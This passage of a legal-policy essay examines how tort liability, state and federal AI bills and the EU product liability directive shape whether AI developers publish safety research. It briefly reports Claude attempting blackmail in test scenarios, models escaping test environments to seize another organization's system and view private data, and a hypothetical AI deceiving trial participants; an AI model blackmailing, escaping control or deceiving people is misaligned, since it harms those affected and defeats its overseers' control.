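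Lawsuits can reveal information that companies would rather keep private. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira developed this argument in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022), which Ramakrishnan cites for the claim that negligence does this better than strict liability. To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to find out what the company tested, what it rejected and who objected. Plaintiffs have less reason to look for this information under strict liability, which does not require proof of fault.

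The car industry provides some evidence for this. Conor Dwyer Reynolds (2016) found that private lawsuits had helped to start safety recalls, and thought that the risk-utility test contributed because it makes plaintiffs pay an engineer to examine the design closely. Lawsuits may also deter companies more through reputational harm than through damages. Ramakrishnan quotes the law professor Brian Fitzpatrick, who wrote that several empirical studies had found this.

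Jacob and Shapira could be right about what happens once a lawsuit has begun, and Wagner about what happens before anyone has done the research. When Meta's documents came out, the public learned a great deal, but people planning similar studies at other technology companies also saw what might become of their work.

### Weil's case for strict liability

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes that developers should pay for the harm their systems cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. Most design-defect law still requires plaintiffs to show that something was wrong with the design. Under Weil's rule, they would not need to prove that a safer design was feasible, so published safety research would matter less as evidence.

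Weil expects strict liability to produce more safeguards than negligence. Negligence would require only that a developer use well-established safety practices, and nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. If a developer could prevent $20 million of harm by spending $5 million to invent a safeguard, it would save $15 million under strict liability. It would save nothing under negligence if courts did not expect developers to invent the safeguard, and once the developer had invented it, courts might expect the developer to use it.

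Under strict liability, companies would have much less reason to hide a remedy, but they would still have reason to hide a danger. Ramakrishnan replies that research linking a product to a harm would become more damaging, because causation would be the main thing plaintiffs still had to prove. Evidence that the company knew of the danger could still increase the damages. The developer deciding whether to publish its weights would also have less reason to hesitate. Under negligence, a jury might find the release itself careless, whereas under strict liability the decision would affect only how easily the developer could be identified.

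Weil's proposal for punitive damages makes this problem worse. In a hypothetical case, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 in harm. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each plaintiff would receive another $20 million in punitive damages. The purpose is to make the company pay for the risk it took, since it could never cover the cost of an actual catastrophe.

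But if the 0.2 per cent estimate came from the company's own researchers, their work would have raised its liability from $10 million to $2.01 billion. An estimate half as large would have saved the company $1 billion. Weil wants safety researchers to develop better ways of estimating such risks, but this rule would give their employers a strong reason to discourage that work. Compulsory liability insurance, as proposed, would help a little because a developer would have to convince an insurer that its system was safe, though the insurer might demand research that the public never saw.

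Bankruptcy creates another difficulty. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets, whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three levels of safety. It can't lose more than it owns, so a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe costs it $50 million on average, although it costs everyone together $2 billion. Adding the price of the safety measures gives these totals:

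| Safety measures | Price | Remaining risk | Total under strict liability | Total under negligence, if "advanced" counts as reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

The developer takes only the basic measures under strict liability, but pays for the advanced ones under negligence because they free it from liability. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would encourage the comprehensive measures too, but the incentive is too weak on these figures. If courts required the comprehensive measures, the developer would do better to spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy.

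More recently, Weil has argued that negligence can't deal with harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the product may itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that has called a danger unsolved in a published paper would therefore be unwise to cite the paper as proof that nothing safer was feasible. The plaintiff would ask why the company had released the model at all, and Ramakrishnan thinks such a defence would invite punitive damages.

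### A model of the decision to publish

Suppose that a company's researchers find a way to make its chatbot safer. The company can adopt the method or not, and can publish the research or keep it. These invented figures show what it expects to lose, mainly in lawsuits:

| Decision | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Publish the method but don't adopt it | $40 million |
| Withhold the method and don't adopt it | $25 million |
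| Adopt the method | $2.5 million, plus the cost of adopting it |

Withholding is cheaper than publishing because plaintiffs may not find the research in discovery. If they do find it, the company expects to lose $40 million, the same as if it had published. If they don't, it expects to lose $10 million, because plaintiffs must then prove by other means that a safer design was feasible. With a 50 per cent chance of each, the expected loss from withholding is $25 million.

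If adopting the method costs c million dollars, a company that controls publication will adopt it when 2.5 + c is less than 25, so the cost must be below $22.5 million. If university researchers have already published the method, the company can no longer withhold it and will adopt it when 2.5 + c is less than 40, so the cost must be below $37.5 million. The company would therefore adopt a safeguard that costs $30 million only if outsiders had published it first.

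The more likely discovery is to find the research, the smaller this difference becomes. If plaintiffs find withheld research with probability q, the company adopts the method when, in millions of dollars,

c < 7.5 + 30q.

If discovery is certain to reveal the research, q is 1 and the limit is $37.5 million regardless of who controls publication. A penalty for concealment can have the same effect. If a jury would add $30 million because the company had hidden its research, even a 50 per cent chance of discovery raises the expected loss from withholding to $40 million. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that injure someone and fail to discover and disclose it.

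The same figures illustrate Wagner's point. If the company never does the research, plaintiffs have nothing to find, and it expects to lose $10 million. It gains from doing the research only if it can then adopt the method for less than $7.5 million. If it expects a safeguard to cost more than that, its cheapest option is to skip the research, unless a jury would punish it for failing to investigate.

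The model leaves out the benefits of publishing, which can attract researchers and customers and help the company show that it was careful. It also leaves out people the old product has already injured. A company that fears their claims, as Liggett did, might reject even a very cheap safeguard.

The model also has only one company. In a real market, a company that has adopted a safeguard can make its rivals easier to sue by publishing it. Companies will tend to publish the safeguards they use and not those they rejected, unless they agree to leave a safeguard out, as the table-saw makers allegedly did. A plaintiff looking for a rejected safeguard should therefore expect to find it in discovery, if at all.

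### Liability and innovation in other industries

To study whether liability makes companies innovate less, the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their spending on research and development. They found that low to moderate liability costs were associated with higher spending, and very high costs with lower spending.

Studies of medical devices also found effects in both directions. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2017) found that when American states limited the liability of health-care providers, inventors patented fewer devices. A likely reason is that doctors who worry about malpractice suits want safer equipment. But Galasso and Luo (2022) found that inventors patented far fewer new implants after a surge in liability risk for companies that supplied implant materials. The suppliers' own patenting did not change significantly.

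These results suggest that moderate liability can encourage AI safeguards and that extreme liability can drive away useful products or suppliers. They are much weaker evidence of whether companies will publish what they learn. A patent describes something its owner may want to sell, but a company can spend heavily on studying its product's dangers without publishing anything about them.

### What AI companies have published

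In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. Of these, 1,178 concerned safety or reliability. After dividing the credit for joint papers, they found that safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities', so by this measure the companies were not avoiding the subject.

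The companies wrote much less about what happens after release. About 4 per cent of their papers dealt with high-risk subjects such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion. Only four papers in the whole collection examined moderation and filtering, which are safeguards a plaintiff might propose. Strauss and colleagues call companies' secrecy about their usage data "an economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure".

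If liability were the main reason for these gaps, universities should not have them, since they rarely have a chatbot to defend. Calculating each subject's share of the papers gives a mixed picture:

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Medical uses | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Sycophancy, persuasion, addiction and similar behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
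| Hallucinations and other errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |

Universities neglected sycophancy and persuasion about as much as companies did, perhaps because universities lacked the data. Companies devoted twice as large a share of their publications to errors as universities did, even though errors had already created legal risks. Liability might explain why companies wrote less about medicine than universities did, but so might the fact that many universities have medical schools.

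The counts for individual subjects are rough because they depend on keywords in titles and abstracts. The researchers found no company papers on addiction or emotional attachment, although OpenAI published its study of emotional use ten days before the period ended. They also left out system cards, where companies report many of their tests. The data stop five months before Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, so they can't show how companies reacted to that suit or later ones.

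AI companies' publishing fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Fear of lawsuits over injuries from chatbots is unlikely to have been the main cause, because the fall affected generative-AI papers in general and most of those suits came later.

AI companies have sometimes published system cards late or not at all. In the spring of 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card, the equivalent of a system card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. Plaintiffs can still use a card that was published late. If there is no card, they have fewer test results to quote, but the company also has no card to cite in its defence.

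Transparency scores are a poor guide to whether companies publish the kind of evidence that matters in these lawsuits. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 index of AI developers, gives Anthropic a point for describing how it acquired Claude's training data. Anthropic's description includes public web pages, paid contractors and users who had agreed to share their data. That may interest an author suing over copyright, but it would not help someone injured by Claude prove that a safer version was feasible. A company's score could change a lot without any change in the evidence about safer designs.

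### Secrets, bad press and lawyers

The best-documented restrictions on publishing seem to have more to do with competition than with liability. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made researchers persuade several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers said the company was especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival ones. A six-month delay can protect a commercial lead, but it does little to stop plaintiffs, who usually have at least a year to sue and can demand unpublished papers in discovery.

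In November 2026, Anthropic gave a similar reason for withholding evidence. METR, an independent evaluator, had used the company's internal data to estimate how much faster its models were improving. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. A person injured by a chatbot would not need this kind of evidence, so liability is an unlikely explanation. Still, outsiders have limited means of checking a company's reasons. Ramakrishnan points out that independent evaluators have a reason not to annoy developers, because they depend on them for access to models.

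Safety research can be a trade secret. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) found that companies developing self-driving cars were reluctant to share crash data partly because knowing how to avoid crashes gave them an advantage over competitors. An AI company that sells reliability to businesses could be reluctant to share a method for preventing dangerous mistakes for the same reason. Companies have a better reason to withhold a paper that explains how to defeat a safeguard, since it might help people do so.

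Bad press also deters companies from publishing. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that in artificial test scenarios Claude had sometimes tried to blackmail people or alert the authorities to apparent wrongdoing. Many news stories presented this as a scandal about Claude, although Anthropic was unusual mainly in publishing the results. Executives at other companies could see without legal advice that publishing similar results might bring them similar coverage. A good deal of research probably also stays unpublished because the result was small and nobody had time to write it up.

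A former OpenAI policy researcher, speaking anonymously, said it had become much harder there to publish on a problem without also offering a solution. If so, a wish to avoid bad headlines explains the practice better than worry about lawsuits, because a paper that contains both gives a plaintiff evidence that the company knew of the problem and that a safer design was feasible.

There is no direct public evidence that a lawyer or a lawsuit stopped OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic from publishing a particular piece of safety research. Ramakrishnan infers the effect from the companies' incentives, as do Strauss and colleagues. The closest evidence concerns Meta, whose lawyers advised researchers to limit studies of teenagers, but that evidence is mainly about social media and virtual reality. The lack of direct evidence doesn't prove much either way, because legal advice is usually confidential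 and most of the chatbot suits have not reached trial.

Being sued did not stop OpenAI from publishing evidence of safety problems in 2025. On 26 August, the day the Raines sued, it admitted in a post that its safeguards weakened in long conversations. Two months later it published estimates of how many users were in distress, which plaintiffs soon quoted. Both posts also described safeguards that OpenAI was introducing or planning, so they fit the model's prediction that companies publish more readily when they have a remedy to announce. OpenAI was also under pressure from the press and politicians, and would have needed to say something even if nobody had sued.

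The evidence that lawsuits lead companies to adopt safeguards is somewhat better, though it rests mostly on timing. Character.AI stopped minors from chatting freely with its characters while it was defending several suits, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT within months of *Raine*. In both cases, regulators and bad publicity may have mattered as much as the prospect of paying damages. Outsiders can see such changes but usually can't see when a company decides not to run a study, so the public record will tend to make liability look more beneficial than it is.

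The law can also compel companies to disclose information that might help plaintiffs. Anthropic had to tell investors about its risks when it prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Almazora (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that the company had warned of possible product liability, negligence and failure-to-warn claims, and had said that the law had not settled whether AI systems were products or services.

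The filing also disclosed that four models had escaped from their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. One found a stored password, took control of another organization's system and viewed a person's private data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected, but it had not previously told the public. A lawyer concerned only with injury claims would have preferred to leave this out, but a company that hides important risks from investors can expect them to sue.

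Anthropic responded to the escapes by suspending some of its cybersecurity tests on unreleased models, according to Almazora. The suspension makes another accident during testing less likely, but the company will also know less about what those models can do. Someone injured by a later model could use the filing to argue that Anthropic knew why such tests mattered and should have found a safer way to run them.

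## American laws and bills that compel, shield or reward safety publication

Securities law required Anthropic to tell investors that its models had escaped from their test environments. California and New York have gone further by requiring AI developers to publish some safety information. Several bills would use other means to influence whether developers publish, such as giving immunity to those that do. A federal law on hospitals takes the opposite approach and encourages safety reports by keeping them out of court.

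### What California and New York make developers publish

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It applies to developers of frontier models, the largest general-purpose AI models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the biggest of these companies must publish a yearly framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from their own internal use of the models. When they release a new model, they must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can meet this requirement.

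New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act closely follows California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its heavier duties apply to developers that have both annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must describe how they decide that a model is dangerous, what safeguards they apply, and how they review whether those safeguards are adequate.

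These laws and bills will do little for the people suing over ChatGPT. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a certain kind, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. OpenAI could therefore comply fully without publishing anything about sycophancy or emotional reliance.

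These documents would be more useful to someone injured in a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help. They might show that the developer knew of the danger, and that it or a rival already had a suitable safeguard. But the New York act doesn't require developers to describe the safeguards they rejected or estimate what those would have cost.

California and New York both let developers redact what they need to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A method for stopping a model from helping with weapons could arguably fall under all four. New York requires the developer to describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and to keep the unredacted text for five years. California has the same five-year rule, according to LexBlog. For a plaintiff, the retention rule may be more useful than the publication itself, because it ensures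 there is a complete document to demand in discovery. It also makes withholding less attractive to the developer, since plaintiffs are more likely to find what it withheld.

In both California and New York, only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the publication rules. The maximum is $1 million in California, according to BillTrack50 (2025), and in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The New York act does not create "a private right of action", so an injured person can't sue solely because a developer failed to publish. But it preserves all "rights or remedies under existing law", and neither state's act makes the published documents inadmissible. A plaintiff with an ordinary negligence claim can therefore use those documents like any other statement by the company.

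If a developer skips a test that its framework promises before every release, New York can fine the developer for breaking its own framework. A private plaintiff could offer the promise as evidence of what reasonable care required. In response, the developer could cite *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), in which New York's highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demanded more than reasonable care.

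The fines also give a cautious company a reason to promise very little, since a vague framework is hard to violate. The two acts will probably produce more documents and make it harder to release a model without a system card. They are likely to have less effect on the adoption of safeguards, because they do not require any particular one. Developers bear most of the cost, including their share of expenses for the New York office that administers that state's act.

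An earlier version of the RAISE Act came closer to product liability law. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to PYMNTS, when someone else's conduct had contributed to the harm, one question under the bill was whether "alternative design or security measures" could have prevented it. The attorney general would have investigated much the same question as an injured plaintiff, but with a state's resources. The amended act dropped this language.

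### Federal bills that could replace the state laws

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on publishing information about catastrophic risks from frontier models, on outside audits and on incident reports. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the bill's targets, but says generally applicable laws would survive. Those should include negligence and product liability law.

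The bill would replace the state rules with stronger ones. Large developers would have to publish a redacted audit report every year. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess whether their safeguards were adequate. Safeguards would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, a standard close to the risk-utility test. The assessors would report at least every six months to the developer and to a Commerce Department official, and would list any "corrective actions" they thought necessary (Rep. Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

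A developer that ignored such a recommendation would struggle to defend itself in court after an accident, because the plaintiff would have a dated proposal for that company's own models, written by specialists who had seen its unredacted files. Osorio and Dixon had much weaker evidence. The bill would therefore give companies a strong reason to adopt the assessors' recommendations. It would do less to encourage publication, because it would let developers redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which appear to include the safeguards themselves.

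The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters story, reports that this bill would create a duty to design AI products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text by mid-September. If "state AI laws" included ordinary negligence claims against AI companies, people like the Raines could lose their existing claims and gain only a duty that did not cover their son's death.

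Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October and would also override some state laws. The company said the wording on this point was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). As of early December, there were no reports that Congress had passed any of these measures.

### The AI LEAD Act's definition of a design defect

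The AI LEAD Act, *S. 2937* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would change what plaintiffs have to prove. It would treat AI systems as products. For claims under the act, this would settle the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a service. Injured people could sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous.

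For design defects, the bill adopts section 2(b) of the Restatement almost word for word. The plaintiff would therefore have to prove that a reasonable alternative design was available when the developer sold or distributed the product.

The bill makes an exception for a "manifestly unreasonable" design but, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out, does not expressly define the term. The Restatement has a similar exception, and its comments give an exploding novelty cigar as an example. A general-purpose chatbot is far more useful than that, so most plaintiffs would still need to show an alternative design. The bill also lets a jury infer a defect from the accident itself if such accidents ordinarily result from defects and this one was not caused solely by something else.

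The bill's requirement to prove an alternative design refers to the part on careless design, but a separate part makes developers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects even if they took "all possible care". A plaintiff could argue that a strict liability claim needs no proof of an alternative design. A developer would reply that Congress can't have meant to let plaintiffs avoid the requirement just by relabeling their claims. Congress could easily fix this ambiguity before passing the bill.

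The bill would also treat a product that does not comply with a safety statute as defective with respect to the risks the statute was meant to reduce. A plaintiff might cite a violation of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but those acts mostly regulate what developers publish, so a missing report probably would not make a product noncompliant.

If the AI LEAD Act passed, published safety methods would become more valuable to plaintiffs, particularly in states where it is unclear whether a chatbot is a product. Companies would have more reason to adopt a cheap safeguard they had already described publicly, but also to keep quiet about one they had decided not to use. Under the bill, the duty to warn depends on what the developer should have foreseen from existing scientific knowledge, so a company would gain little by hiding its own study if university researchers had already found the same danger.

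The bill would apply to suits filed after it passed, even those over earlier injuries. That would help people already hurt, but it can't influence papers that companies have already published. Developers would presumably pass some of the cost of the added liability on to customers. California plaintiffs would probably keep the benefit of *Barker*, because the bill allows states to give stronger protection.

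The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, supports the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. The bill has made little visible progress since September 2025, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as "Introduced" in late August 2026. A draft from Sen. Blackburn's office includes a title with almost the same headings as the bill, so its provisions could return in a larger bill.

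### Immunity in return for publishing

Illinois considered a bill that was much more favorable to developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would have shielded a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report summarizing its tests and what it had done about the risks. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

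A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill would not have affected the suits by Lines or the Raines. Oddly, under the bill, a developer whose carelessness helped a terrorist seriously injure 99 people could have had to compensate all of them, but could have owed nothing to anyone if the attack had seriously injured 100. The bill created no fund for victims, so they would have borne the cost.

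The conditions for this immunity were easy to meet. The protocol needed to contain only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, thresholds and safeguards, and no provision required the safeguards to be good. Developers could redact "proprietary information" as well as trade secrets. A developer could skip both documents for a new model if it didn't reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. The bill also accepted compliance with another state's similar framework. A developer that already had to publish under SB 53 could therefore have argued that it qualified for immunity in Illinois without publishing anything more.

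The bill would have removed one reason to hide a safer method, because a plaintiff could no longer have used the method to prove negligence after a catastrophe. But the bill made an exception for recklessness, which usually means ignoring a known risk. A company that followed a thin safety protocol and found nothing would therefore have been safer in court than one that found a serious danger and released the model anyway. The second company deserves to be liable, but the exception would still have given both companies a reason to avoid studying dangers closely.

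SB 3444 stalled in the Illinois Senate, with no committee vote listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The Senate extended the deadline several times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May. Illinois legislators passed a different bill, SB 315, which requires large developers to publish safety information and undergo a yearly outside audit. SB 315 contains no private right of action, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

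### Ball's certified developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorize private bodies to certify AI developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models, such as fraud or cyberattacks. Several certifiers would compete, because Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly.

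This certification scheme would serve the public better than SB 3444, provided that the certifiers are strict. To qualify, a developer would have to persuade a certifier who understood its systems, not just post a summary. Certification would also cover the whole company, including its research practices and unreleased models.

Ball also notes that rivals who share safety information directly may break antitrust law, and that a certifier could act as an intermediary. It could tell each developer which methods had worked for the others. A certifier might also have helped the table-saw makers, because if it had required the brake from all of them, none would have had to adopt it first.

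The effect on publication is less clear. Ball says such a system should encourage, among other things, telling the public about models' risks and evaluations. But a certifier can read a company's unpublished research, so a plaintiff suing an uncertified rival might never learn that a safeguard existed. The plan would probably do more to encourage the adoption of safeguards than the publication of research, at least among companies that joined.

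Under Ball's plan, victims of misuse would bear the losses. If a hacker used a certified company's model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could sue only the hacker, who might be abroad, unidentified or broke. The scope of the protection would also depend on the meaning of "misuse". In its answer in *Raine*, OpenAI attributes the boy's death partly to his own misuse of ChatGPT. If courts accepted that reading, a protection aimed mainly at fraud and hacking would extend to the suits over suicide and delusions. A legislature that wanted to preserve those claims would need to exclude them from the protection expressly.

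### Keeping hospital safety reports out of court

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send reports and analyses of medical errors to patient safety organizations, which compare problems across many hospitals and advise on preventing them. The act generally keeps this material out of discovery and evidence in malpractice suits, though hospitals can still be held liable for the errors. It does not protect medical records, billing information or other original records, even if the hospital sends copies to the safety organization.

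Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the prescribed dose. The patient can still obtain the prescription and the chart, question the nurse, and hire an expert to explain what went wrong. But the patient can't obtain the hospital's analysis for the safety organization, which might show that two drugs had nearly identical labels. Like the rule on later safety improvements, the act keeps some evidence out of one person's case to try to prevent later injuries.

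It is hard to tell how well this has worked. The federal health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that more than half of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and that 80 per cent of those thought its feedback had helped prevent later errors. These figures are encouraging, but they do not show how many errors the hospitals would have reported without the privilege, and the Affordable Care Act gave larger hospitals another reason to join. The inspector general also found that uncertainty about the legal protection was still a problem.

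In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the Supreme Court of Florida held that a hospital could not use the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act to withhold error reports that state law required it to keep. Under a similar rule for AI, plaintiffs could obtain the documents that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require, and only additional, voluntary research would be protected.

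The hospital model fits AI research badly. An outside doctor can usually work out from a patient's chart what careful treatment would have been, but a chat log is little help in determining whether the company could have trained the model differently. The best evidence of that is often the company's own experiment. If a privilege covered the experiment, the plaintiff could lose the only proof that the safer design worked. Liggett, for example, could have used such a privilege to withhold its research on the palladium cigarette.

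A narrower privilege might be worth trying. It could cover a developer's candid analysis of an accident, written for a safety organization that shares the lessons with the developer's rivals, while leaving chat logs, test results and model versions open to discovery. Companies would probably share more with one another. They might not publish more if the privilege followed the hospital act, which keeps protected reports confidential as well as privileged. Injured users would still lose some useful evidence, since an honest analysis often explains what the raw results mean.

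### Ramakrishnan's penalties

Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for failing to discover and disclose a danger. These would apply to ignorance as well as concealment, so a company could not escape them by closing its laboratory, as R.J. Reynolds did. They would encourage developers to do research and publish it, at their own expense. But it would be hard to decide what a company should have discovered. After an accident, the experiment that would have revealed the danger tends to look obvious, and juries might punish a developer for missing something that nobody was looking for.

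The penalty would also have to be large enough to outweigh the help that publishing a danger gives to plaintiffs with ordinary claims.

Ramakrishnan's other penalty, for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer had taken, would mainly affect safeguards that cost more than the ordinary damages a company would avoid by adopting them. In the invented table-saw market, a manufacturer without the brake paid $20 million in claims if its rival had one. If the brake cost $25 million a year, fitting it would cost $26 million, including $1 million in remaining claims, so the manufacturer would leave it off. A $10 million penalty would raise the cost of leaving it off to $30 million, and the manufacturer would fit it.

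The penalty would do nothing if neither manufacturer had the brake, because there would be no rival to compare with. It might even make an agreement to keep the brake off the market more attractive, since a single adopter would expose all the others to penalties. On the other hand, a company that had already adopted a safeguard would have a good reason to publish it, since its rivals would then have to copy it or risk the penalty. Small developers could suffer most if courts ignored differences in size or product when comparing companies, because the penalty could force a start-up to copy a safeguard that only made sense for OpenAI.

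Ramakrishnan also wants courts to help plaintiffs who cannot point to an alternative design. If a model behaved much as a human criminal would, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, the plaintiff could take a negligence claim to the jury without further evidence of breach. A developer would then gain less by hiding a safer method, because the plaintiff could often reach the jury without evidence of it. Evidence that the developer had known about the method could still persuade the jury to find against the developer.

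Ramakrishnan does not think any change to liability rules can fully remove the incentive to avoid finding and disclosing dangers. The article therefore calls for government bodies or neutral experts with the power to check that developers are investigating risks properly. The FRONTIER Act's compulsory assessors are closer to this proposal than Ball's certifiers, since a company that preferred not to know could decline certification.

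## The European Union's product liability directive and the test of available knowledge

Ramakrishnan proposed penalties to stop American developers from benefiting from ignorance. European product liability law already reduces the benefit of ignorance, because a manufacturer can escape liability for an unknown danger only by proving that the science of the day could not have revealed it. The injured person does not have to prove negligence. Research therefore matters more as proof that someone could have found a problem than as proof that the company could have fixed it.

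### What the directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability directive from 1985. It applies to products that companies first supply in the EU after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still govern older ones. (The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products released on that day under neither directive until a correction in May.)

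The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open it, extend this to AI systems and to software used through the cloud, so a company could not avoid the directive by calling its chatbot a service. Free products count too if the company supplies them commercially. One recital excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book, and a chatbot company may argue that its replies are information. That argument seems weak, since the same recital covers damage that software causes when it runs.

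People can claim for death, physical injury, "medically recognised damage to psychological health", damage to property and the loss of personal data. A European in Michael Lines's position could therefore claim for a psychiatric illness, but not for distress that no doctor would recognize as one. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, privacy breaches or discrimination. Only people can claim, so a business attacked with the help of an open-weight model would have to rely on other laws.

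A chatbot released in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. The new rules could apply if its maker later changes it substantially, for instance with an update that alters its performance in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee and makes it more dangerous. Companies and claimants will probably argue about which updates are substantial.

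Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. In late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve states had drafts, and five had made no publicly known progress. On 1 December, Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) told German readers that the new rules would cover apps and AI from the 9th. Three days later, Austria's government still had no bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A directive does not bind private companies directly, so where a state is late, an injured person has to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

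The directive also leaves gaps. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither supplied the product nor put it into service, which would probably exclude most accidents during testing. The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after incidents involving AI agents, some of them before commercial release. Members of the European Parliament disagree about the idea. A Green member who wants new rules said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative", according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

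### Defectiveness without a safer alternative

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Judges consider all the circumstances, including the design, foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any ability to keep learning after release. Many American courts require proof of a reasonable alternative design, but Article 7 does not. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes, which addresses the argument that nobody specifies a model's behaviour line by line.

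In the English High Court, Mr Justice Burton examined the similar wording of the 1985 directive in *A & Others v National Blood Authority & Others* (2001). The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from transfusions and blood products. According to Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment* (2001), doctors had known of the danger since the 1970s and thought 1 to 3 per cent of British blood was infected. No test for the virus existed until 1989, and British screening began in 1991. The blood authority argued that patients could not expect the impossible. Burton held that they were entitled to expect uninfected blood, and that it did not matter whether the authority could have avoided the infection.

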